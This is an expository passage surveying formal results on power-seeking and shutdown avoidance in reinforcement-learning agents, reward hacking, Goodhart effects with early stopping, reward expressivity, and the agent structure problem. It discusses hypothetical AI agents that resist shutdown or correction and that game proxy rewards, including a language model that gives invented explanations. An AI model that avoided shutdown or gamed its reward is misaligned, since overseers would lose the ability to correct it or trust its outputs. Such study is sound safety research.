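The result also depends on which reward functions are plausible. If the ten rooms on the left differ only in the colour of their wallpaper, and every plausible reward function ignores wallpaper, then those rooms all have the same reward. Going right is then best in four of the six ways to assign three different rewards, just as before. But the theorems permute the reward of each room separately, so they count many functions in which wallpaper matters a great deal. Excluding those functions requires information about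 which goals are likely, which the counting argument doesn't provide.

### Chance and loops

Random transitions can break the symmetry that the theorems require. Suppose the doors to B and C are faulty, so the agent reaches the room it chose 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Going left still leads to A for certain. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into a 90:10 mixture, so the right side no longer contains a copy of the left.

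With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, going right is still best in four cases out of six, but with rewards of 0, 95 and 100, it is best in only two. If A gives 95, for example, the agent can expect at most 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 on the right, so it goes left. The missing symmetry can therefore change the result as well as make it harder to prove. Turner and colleagues mention irregular randomness as a limit of their theorems and suggest looking for results about options that are almost copies.

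Loops cause a different problem, because few choices close off any options if the agent can always return to where it was. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' powers differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. In the three-room corridor from the beginning, all three rooms have the same power when γ = 1, because the agent can get from any room to any other.

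An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to everything available from the other and more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions.

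The theorems therefore apply best to choices that the agent can't undo and where each option leads to separate outcomes. Shutdown often fits this description, at least in a model where nobody turns the agent on again.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

An optimal agent has powers that no real agent has. For example, some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a similar problem. In one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. There are 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, so an agent that tries them at random will practically never find the two that lead to the third and fourth outcomes.

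If the outcomes have random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 in the second state and 2/3 in the first. An agent that knows only the common actions has a power of 1/2 in the second state. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of power, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. This version of power grows as the agent learns more about the environment.

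In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli remove the assumption of optimality from the counting argument. They consider any procedure that turns a set of parameters, such as a reward function, into a choice. A procedure is retargetable from left to right if, whenever some parameters make left more likely, a permutation of them makes right more likely. Given enough suitable permutations, most permuted versions of any set of parameters favour right.

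For example, suppose an agent picks one of the three final rooms with a probability proportional to e^reward, so that it often makes mistakes. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, it goes left 67% of the time if A has the highest reward. It goes right 76% of the time if A has the middle reward and 91% of the time if A has the lowest. Right is again the more likely choice in four of the six cases. An agent that always seeks the lowest reward also goes right in four cases, those where the lowest reward is in B or C. The argument therefore depends on how many outcomes the parameters can steer the agent towards, not on the agent's competence.

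The added assumption is that training is retargetable. An agent that never tries the right-hand passage in training may go left whatever reward the engineers put in B and C, in which case its training procedure would not be retargetable. More capable methods explore better, so they seem more likely to meet the condition, but someone has to show this for each method and environment.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, shows that the tendency also grows stronger with the number of options. If the right passage led to nine final rooms instead of two, going right would be best in 90% of permutations. The dissertation uses the theorems to draw the strong conclusion that, because most goals conflict with human ones, a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

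Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar take training data into account in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They define training-compatible goals as those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

The swapping argument shows why training may not determine whether an agent prefers shutdown. Suppose an agent has learned what to do in a warehouse and then meets four final states for the first time, one of which is shutdown. Because the agent never reached these states in training, every permutation of their rewards fits the training data equally well. If the four rewards are all different and each permutation is equally likely to be part of the learned goal, shutdown has the highest reward of the four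 with probability 1/4.

Besides the assumptions about the environment, this result requires that the agent has learned something that works like a reward function and acts on it in new situations. All goals compatible with training must also be about equally likely to be learned. But training methods may favour some of these goals, such as simple ones or ones that resemble what the agent already pursued. Engineers can also reward shutdown in training, and swaps that lower the reward for shutdown would then no longer fit the data.

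### What the theorems add to the case for AI risk

Some researchers use instrumental convergence to argue that advanced AI could permanently take control from humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much the theorems support this argument and raises five challenges.

The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument requires agents that pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Defenders can reply that Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved the larger conclusion, and only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Avoiding shutdown is also a problem in itself, because people rely on being able to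 turn off a machine that misbehaves. But the theorems then supply at most one step in the argument, and the step from avoiding shutdown to taking control needs separate support.

A more basic objection, which Thorstad calls the problem of designer neutrality, is that engineers don't draw reward functions at random. An agent acts on the reward function it has, so other permutations don't affect its behaviour. The count matters only if engineers could easily have ended up with one of those permutations by mistake, and the theorems don't show how likely that is. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The result on training-compatible goals answers the objection better, because it describes how engineers can choose good rewards and still get an agent with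 a different goal. Its weakness is that it assumes the compatible goals are about equally likely.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in the theorems have no morality. A person who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her has more immoral options than moral ones, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to choose an immoral one. Existing language models can reproduce many human moral judgments, so an advanced system would probably know that disempowering humanity is wrong. Turner replies that an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle what would motivate an AI. The example of the old lady works because people know a lot about what motivates a decent person, and they know much less about what motives training instils in an AI.

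The challenge about the durability of the threat returns to the problem of splitting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the alternatives, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, there is an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that all of Dreamland is much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

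The best reply is that Dreamland attracts an optimal agent only if the agent's reward function gives different values to different states there. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world would value those states about equally and would have no more reason to enter Dreamland than to shut down. This explains why Dreamland may not work as a safety measure. But anyone who gives this reply must drop the claim that each state's reward is equally open to permutation, and so largely concedes the second half of the dilemma.

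Thorstad calls the remaining challenge the wise fool problem. The argument depends on agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems model them with simple reinforcement learning, which can't capture even human thought. Defenders can fairly answer part of this, because the theorems don't restrict how an optimal agent works out its actions and so allow for any amount of reasoning. But the theorems do assume that the agent's choices follow from rewards attached to states, and a sophisticated agent might weigh reasons for and against shutdown in some other way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training with different rewards would produce agents with different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove.

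### Random desires in decision theory

A different model produces a narrower list of common tendencies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all the possible ones. He gives every way the world could turn out its own independent value, and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He finds three biases:

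- towards choices that leave less to chance
- towards choices that preserve her present desires
- towards choices that give her more choices later

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, although these may sometimes coincide with having more choices later. He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise waste time by collecting resources first.

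The bias towards more choices agrees with the theorem of Turner and his co-authors, and the bias against chance agrees with the example of the faulty doors. The two biases can conflict, because a plan with many later choices is often harder to predict. In an exchange with critics, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

Critics can object to the way he draws Sia's desires at random. If the value of one possible world is independent of the value of a very similar one, Sia could love a world and hate another that differs by a single atom. Real goals are probably more regular, and regular goals might have more means in common. For example, almost any large building project needs materials, even though random desires over exact arrangements of atoms might not favour collecting them. But a defender of instrumental convergence who makes this reply has to specify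 which goals are likely, and can no longer argue from ignorance about them.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler question the bias towards preserving desires. They argue that instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's goals) doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, goal preservation, an important item on Bostrom's list, needs some other justification. The theorems about keeping options open are unaffected, because their reward function never changes.

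### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies was misguided. This fits his argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward and generally doesn't produce agents that pursue reward itself. If he is right, a theorem about policies that maximise reward has little bearing on what training produces, even though its proof is sound.

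Defenders of the theorems can reply that retargetability requires only that different rewards in training lead to different behaviour, in a way that follows the permutations. The agent need not be optimal or care about reward. Turner's account of training allows for this, since different rewards would strengthen different computations. But his account also makes the condition harder to check, because the result would depend on what the agent was doing when it earned reward, and swapping the rewards of two states need not swap the behaviour that training produces.

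Evaluations of whether trained models resist shutdown can help show whether those models behave as the theorem's extensions assume. They can't confirm or refute the theorem itself, because it is about optimal policies across all permutations of a reward function.

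## Theorems about wrongly specified rewards

The theorems about keeping options open compare a reward with its permutations. Engineers more often face a single mismatch, where the agent trains on a proxy for the reward they want it to do well on. The proxy may leave out a penalty that nobody thought to include, or a program may have estimated it from people's ratings. An unrestricted policy class lets theorists study such mismatches without considering what a particular network can represent.

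### Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Replacing π with π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count. Some pairs of rewards are safe for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards put all the policies in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same return.

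In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each room. The rewards below are in that order.

| Training reward | Intended reward | Hackable? | Choices in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | no | |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 | no | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 | yes | attic and bedroom; kitchen |

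These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it could also decide by tossing a coin. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a training return of 0.5 and an intended return of 0.5, while one that always cleans just the kitchen has a training return of 0 and an intended return of 1. The two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders, so the pair is now hackable, although neither reward has changed. The pair in the third row becomes hackable in a similar way.

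Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about sets of randomised policies in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. If a set contains a policy and all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities, then on that set any two rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

This follows from the geometry of the polytope of visit distributions. For the agent with two rooms, which can stay or move, the polytope is a quadrilateral, and under each reward the policies with equal return lie on parallel lines. If the lines for two rewards cross, a small change to any policy inside the quadrilateral can raise its return under one reward and lower it under the other. If the lines are parallel, the two rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the opposite order. Two rewards therefore avoid a reversal only if they are equivalent or at least one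 is trivial.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when bad policies are discarded. The policies within 0.001 of the optimal return still have volume, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to the policies that take one action at least 99.9% of the time in every state, since they have volume too.

Finite sets are different because their policies are separate points. Rotating a reward's lines a little may not change the order of any two points, and two points tie before their order reverses. If the rotation stops at such a tie, the resulting reward is neither equivalent to the original nor hackable with it. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove that every reward has a non-trivial partner of this kind on a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies. They also work through an environment that matches the two rooms. Rewards can produce only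 12 of the 24 possible rankings of its four deterministic policies, and any reward that ties three of the policies ties all four.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the original statement of this result by requiring that the visit distributions not all lie on one line. A set of two policies is the simplest exception, since every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other.

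### What a hackable reward does in training

A hackable pair of rewards does not always lead to a bad result. Suppose the agent with two rooms trains on a reward of 1 for every step that begins in room 2, while the intended reward also subtracts 0.2 for every move.

| Policy | Training return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in both rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Leave room 1, toss a coin in room 2 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
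| Leave room 1, stay in room 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The first two rows show that the pair is hackable. But the policy in the last row is the best under both rewards, so an agent that trains for long enough does well. Short training is not always safer, because an agent that starts from the first policy and stops at the second does worse than if it had not trained.

The theorem still applies when training is short, because even a tiny region around the starting policy has volume. It also applies when a penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy, although the agent can lose less in a smaller region. However, a training run passes through only a limited sequence of policies, and the theorem doesn't imply that this sequence will include a reversal. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not come close to guaranteeing hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which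 optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low training return and a high intended return even if training is very unlikely to find them. An agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident, so the existence of a policy that would is no reason to distrust the reward for washing dishes.

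Whether the theorem applies to a neural network depends on which policies the network can produce. It applies if the network can make every small change to some policy's probabilities. If the network's policies form only a curve or a surface inside the polytope, the theorem doesn't settle whether a non-trivial unhackable pair exists. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set without volume that allows such a pair and another where a similar attempt to find one fails. In practice, computers store numbers with finite precision, so every network has finitely many policies. The result for finite sets guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that the engineer has found it.

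A guarantee for a very small set of policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is not hackable with the intended one on a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the corrected reward. Switching from the reference policy to the optimised one therefore can't raise the corrected return while lowering the intended one. The proof doesn't cover the policies that training passes through between the two.

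Skalse and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for one narrow task can conflict with human values in general. If those values can themselves be written as a reward, the two rewards are hackable on the set of all policies unless they are equivalent or one is trivial. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training, and testing the resulting policy before anyone uses it. The advice to test is sound even for readers who find the definition of hackability too strict, because it doesn't depend on how often reversals occur.

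### The same problem with a wrong model

An agent may have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this case. If the agent's model and the true model have different transition probabilities, one policy may look better than another in the agent's model but be worse in reality. On any set of policies with volume, this happens for every pair of models that are neither equivalent nor trivial.

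The return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. The new proof uses the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. It compares the directions in which the return rises under the two models. If these differ at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, the two models rank all policies alike. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case. The parallel result for finite sets of policies fails, and the paper gives a counterexample with no interesting safe pair of models.

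The paper also asks how long an agent can plan before the reversals become large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every state and action, the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability. There is then no pair of policies that the model and reality rank in opposite orders by more than ε each, provided that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 11, so the guarantee holds up to a discount factor of about 0.91. Making the model a hundred times as accurate raises the right-hand side only to 101. Unlike the theorem about volume, this guarantee covers every set of policies, including those of a neural network, so it holds for any training length or penalty.

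### When more optimisation lowers the intended return

Reversals are more worrying if training tends to lead to them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope to explain how training on a reward can first help and then harm.

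Suppose the agent with two rooms is a courier that should carry parcels from room 1 to room 2. The intended reward is 1 for every move out of room 1, but the engineer gives it 1 for every step that begins in room 2, where a busy courier often is. The agent starts by choosing its action by coin toss in each room, then changes its visit distribution in whichever direction raises the training return fastest.

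| Stage | Chance of leaving room 1 | Chance of leaving room 2 | Training return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the polytope | 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the agent leaves room 1 more often and room 2 less often, and it delivers more parcels. At the edge of the polytope, it always leaves room 1, so it can increase the training return only by leaving room 2 less often. It then makes fewer trips back for parcels, and the intended return falls back to its starting value. The best policy would always move, for an intended return of 1.

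Whether such a fall occurs depends on the angle between the rewards. A reward is a list of numbers, one for each state and action, so it has a direction in the space of visit distributions. Karwowski and colleagues project each reward onto the space that contains the polytope, which removes the part that doesn't affect the order of policies, and then measure the angle between the projected rewards. An angle of 0° means the rewards are equivalent. If the angle is below 90°, a path that starts inside the polytope always improves the intended return until it meets the first edge.

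The angle is about 66° for the courier. For the earlier intended reward, which subtracted 0.2 per move, it is about 24°. Training follows the same path in both cases because the training reward is the same. With the earlier intended reward, the intended return rises throughout, from 0.8 at the start to 1.13 at the edge and 1.4 at the end.

### A rule for stopping early

An engineer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop before any harm is possible. Let ηᵢ be the list of discounted visits to each state and action after training step i, and let R₁ be the projected training reward. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at the first step for which

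[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

The left-hand side is the training return gained per unit of distance in the space of visits. It is largest when the agent moves in the direction of the training reward, and it shrinks as the edges of the polytope force the path away from that direction. If the next step is at an angle φ to the training reward, its angle to the intended reward could be as large as φ + θ. Once this sum exceeds 90°, the step might lower the intended return.

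Inside the quadrilateral, the path follows the training reward, so φ is 0°. Along the edge, φ is about 53°. For the courier, the sum is 53 + 66 = 119°, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the intended return is highest. For the reward that penalizes moving, the sum is 53 + 24 = 77°, so the rule correctly lets training continue to the end.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the fall is in grid worlds of up to 14 × 14 squares, tree-shaped environments, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them in different proportions to make proxies at various angles. The intended return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often engineers' own proxies fail. Wider angles tended to produce larger falls, with a correlation of 0.29,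 while the number of states made no significant difference.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. But it must allow for the worst reward within the angle θ, so it often stops while the intended return is still rising. The average loss ranged from about 10% of the intended reward in random environments to 44% in a grid world with a cliff. An engineer would accept such a loss only where avoiding harm matters more than performance.

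These experiments varied the strength of a preference for random actions rather than the number of training steps. Weakening that preference changed the agent in much the same way as longer training would. A strong enough penalty on optimisation can therefore prevent the fall, but a weak one only delays it. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty, based on θ, that maximises the return guaranteed for every intended reward within that angle.

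The test behind the stopping rule applies to any two policies, including those a neural network produces. An engineer could apply it to successive versions of a network, and an irregular training path would at worst make the rule stop too soon. However, visit distributions are hard to estimate in large environments, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ.

### Small average errors in a learned reward

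When a program learns a reward from examples, engineers usually judge the reward by its average error on similar examples. Karwowski and colleagues note that a reward can be accurate on its training data and still produce bad behaviour, because optimisation changes how often the agent visits each state.

For example, suppose a certain state appears once in every 10,000 steps of a robot's recordings. The learned reward is 1 in this state, where the intended reward is 0, and is exact everywhere else. Its average error on the recordings is 0.0001. If the robot can stay in that state and no other behaviour earns more than 0.9 per step, the optimal policy for the learned reward is to go there and stay. Once there, the robot earns an intended reward of 0 per step, when another policy could have earned up to 0.9.

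The loss from optimising a learned reward can be bounded if the data cover every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/p. The chosen policy is then at most 2ε/p per step worse than the best one, because the learned reward may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best. With 10,000 states, four actions and data spread evenly over all pairs, p is 1/40,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 per step requires an average error of at most about 0.00000125. In the environment with 100 yes-or-no variables, no realistic amount of data gives useful coverage.

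This problem becomes smaller if the agent stays close to the behaviour in the data. If it visits every pair at most ten times as often as the pair appears in the data, its own average error is at most 10ε. Short training and penalties for departing from the data both help keep the agent close, though neither sets such a limit by itself. A restricted policy class helps only if it excludes the policies that exploit the errors.

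Results for language models are consistent with this. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models on learned rewards and scored them with a separate "gold standard" reward. That score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and it fell less when the reward model was larger or trained on more data.

### Tasks that no reward can express

So far, the intended behaviour has been optimal for some reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether such a reward always exists. They describe a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies and look for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. The reward must be Markov, so it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

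Suppose the agent in the two rooms should settle in one of them, and either will do. One acceptable policy leaves room 1 and stays in room 2, and the other stays in room 1 and leaves room 2. This is an exclusive-or task, since the agent must choose "move" in exactly one room. No Markov reward can express it. If both policies are optimal, then "stay" and "move" are both optimal in each room, so the unacceptable policies of staying in both rooms and moving in both rooms are optimal too.

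The acceptable policies are opposite corners of the quadrilateral, and a linear function that is highest at two opposite corners must be constant over the whole shape. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) states more generally that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward only if it consists of all the policies that choose freely from a fixed list of actions in each state. So no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

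Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, which lets the acceptable policies have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to stay in room 1 and leave room 2. A reward of 1 for each step that begins in room 2 gives the acceptable policies returns of 1, 1 and 1.5 and the unacceptable one a return of 0.5, so it meets the looser requirement, but no reward meets the strict one. For the exclusive-or task in these rooms, no reward meets even the looser requirement.

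No reward can express a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, because every reward gives them the same return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines preferences between policies by the outcomes they produce. Two such policies produce the same outcomes, so this definition excludes a preference between them.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether a set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward. The method of Abel and colleagues calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming to search for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and the others lower returns. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions.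 In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets of very different policies were less likely to have one.

More training can't solve this problem, because the difficulty is in which policies the reward makes optimal. An agent might still stop at an acceptable policy, or a penalty might keep it near one, but then the starting point or the penalty has specified part of the task. Restricting the policy class can make a task expressible. For example, if the policy of staying in both rooms were unavailable to the two-room agent, a negative reward for every move would make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal.

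Adding memory to the state also helps. Abel and colleagues give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, a task that no reward based on position alone can express. If the state also records the previous direction, the engineer can reward the agent for repeating it. Another option is a reward with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such a reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

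### Small changes of reward that move the optimum

Even when an acceptable policy is optimal, other policies may tie with it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how small changes in the reward affect the optimal policy. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy can still change completely, because it depends on which action has the highest Q-value.

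Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer, whether it gives a sound explanation or a shorter, invented one. Both responses are optimal. If the engineer adds a bonus of 0.001 for short responses, only the one with the invented explanation is optimal. Xu proves that the optimal policy can jump like this whenever a state has several tied best actions. If the policy first chooses evenly among m tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is 90% for ten actions. If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward.

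The proof relies on table entries being independent. Xu raises the Q-value of one tied action by a small amount ε, leaves the other tied actions unchanged, and solves the Bellman equation for a reward with exactly these optimal Q-values. No reward changes by more than (1 + γ)ε. A reward model with shared parameters may be unable to make such a precise change, though other changes can also break the tie.

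To apply this to language models, Xu treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With a limit on length, there are finitely many states and actions, so the theorem's continuity conditions hold automatically. The stronger assumption is that training finds an optimal policy for the reward. The propositions about jumps also require exact ties, which are common when a program marks answers right or wrong but rare when a learned reward gives each answer its own score.

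Near-ties between actions can cause similar changes. If the rewards change by up to δ, the best action is sure to remain the best only if its lead in Q-value is more than 2δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the lead must be more than 0.2.

A jump doesn't reduce the return under the original reward, because the tied actions were equally good. The jump matters only if those actions differ in something the reward leaves out. Xu uses the theory to explain why models ignore format instructions or give reasoning that doesn't support their answers, but an incomplete reward is enough to explain these failures. If only the final answer counts, maximising the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning, whether or not the policy jumps. The theorem adds an explanation of why a small adjustment to the reward might change such behaviour abruptly.

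The jump disappears if training stops after a fixed number of steps with exact gradients, because a softmax policy then depends continuously on the reward, although the change can still be steep. For a network with shared parameters, a switch in one situation may also change its behavior in others, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Some bonuses and penalties also smooth the jump. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it also makes behaviour more random. For two responses whose rewards differ by 0.001, a bonus with weight 0.1 gives the better one a probability of 50.25%. With a weight of 0.0001, the probability is 99.995%, so under a weak bonus a small change in reward can still change the policy sharply. Engineers who train language models more often penalise departures from the original model, which Xu describes as a way of breaking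 ties. If the original model gave the sound explanation 90% of the time, a penalty with weight 0.1 would keep it at about 89.9% despite the bonus for short responses.

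## What good behaviour implies about a policy's knowledge and structure

Doing well in many situations does not prove that an agent knows how its environment works or plans ahead. The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which can reproduce any finite amount of behaviour, and so anything we could observe, by storing the agent's response to each situation. The table for the corridor of three rooms lists "right" for every room, as a planner would choose, but it contains no description of the corridor and no comparison of plans.

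In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block applied this idea to conversation. He imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as the programmers do, but Block argued that the intelligence it showed would be theirs. On this view, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

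Block's machine is too large to build. If a person can make any of a million remarks on each of ten turns, the machine needs replies for about 10⁶⁰ sequences of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle, but for real agents the size of the table matters a great deal.

### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, describes this implication as a conjecture that nobody has yet stated formally.

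Garrabrant does not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because something agent-like may have had to fill it in. In his longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture can be in the program, in its history, or in the process that drew someone's attention to it. Block's machine was made by programmers, and the seven-piece chess tables came from a program that worked through the consequences of every move, although the finished files only store the results. This version of the conjecture is easier to defend but less useful for predicting what the finished system will do in a new situation.

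Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for the structure inside the policy itself. His working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, and a representation of values that picks the preferred outcome. He proposes running many policies in many environments and keeping only those that meet two conditions:

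- By a given time, the policy's performance is close enough to the ideal.
- The policy's description is short enough.

The limit on length is meant to exclude tables. Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions. A table with a row for every sequence of observations needs 8,190 rows to cover the first 12 steps and 16,382 to cover the first 13. At one bit per row, a limit of 10,000 bits excludes any full table that covers 13 or more steps. Altair expects the remaining policies to have more and more agent structure as the running time grows and both conditions become stricter.

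The environments have to be varied for this to work. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that keeps to the left wall always finds the exit without a world model. The limit on length can't be too strict, because no ten-line program performs well everywhere, so Altair never sets the limit below the length of an actual agent.

Altair would like a formula that takes a trained model's size, running time and performance and gives the minimum amount of agent structure the model must have. This is not yet a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition. He says he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Researchers have proved theorems about parts of the question, beginning with how much information about its environment a good policy must contain.

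### What an optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much someone would learn from seeing an environment's optimal policy if they already knew the states, actions and rewards but had no idea where the actions lead. For n states and m actions, they would learn exactly n log₂ m bits.

A uniform probability distribution over all possible sets of transition probabilities represents complete ignorance of the environment. The reward depends only on the state and must differ between at least two states. Each bit of information halves the volume of environments that remain possible. With three states and two actions, there are eight deterministic policies. If each is optimal in an eighth of the environments, learning which one is optimal reduces the volume to an eighth and so gives 3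 bits.

The main step of the proof shows that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. It works by swapping actions:

1. Take two policies, such as "right, right, right" and "right, left, right" for three rooms, and any environment in which "right, right, right" is optimal.
2. In every room where the two policies differ, swap the effects of their actions. Here they differ only in room 2. If "right" led from there to room 3 with probability 0.7 and "left" did so with probability 0.1, "left" now has the 0.7 and "right" the 0.1.
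3. In the new environment, "right, left, right" moves between the rooms with exactly the probabilities that "right, right, right" had in the old one, so it has the same return.
4. Every other policy also has a partner with the same return, which it reaches by exchanging "left" and "right" in room 2. Since nothing beat "right, right, right" before, nothing beats "right, left, right" now.
5. Making the same swap again restores the original environment, and swapping numbers doesn't change volumes. The two policies are therefore optimal in equal volumes of environments.

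Reversing the controls in any set of rooms in the corridor from the beginning changes the best action in those rooms and no others. Each choice of rooms to reverse, including none, gives a different version of the corridor, and each of the eight policies is optimal in exactly one version.

Ties could still spoil the count, because an environment with two optimal policies would belong to two shares. Harwood and colleagues show that such environments have no volume. The difference in return between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind (real analytic) that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. They then construct an environment in which the two returns differ, which rules out zero everywhere. If V is the total volume, learning the optimal policy therefore reduces the uncertainty by

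log₂ V − log₂(V / mⁿ) = n log₂ m

The result holds for discounted rewards, for average reward per step, and for total reward over a fixed number of steps. If there is only one step, the result also requires that every state have some chance of being the start state, because the policy's entries for any other state would have no effect on the return.

### Why this is much less than a model

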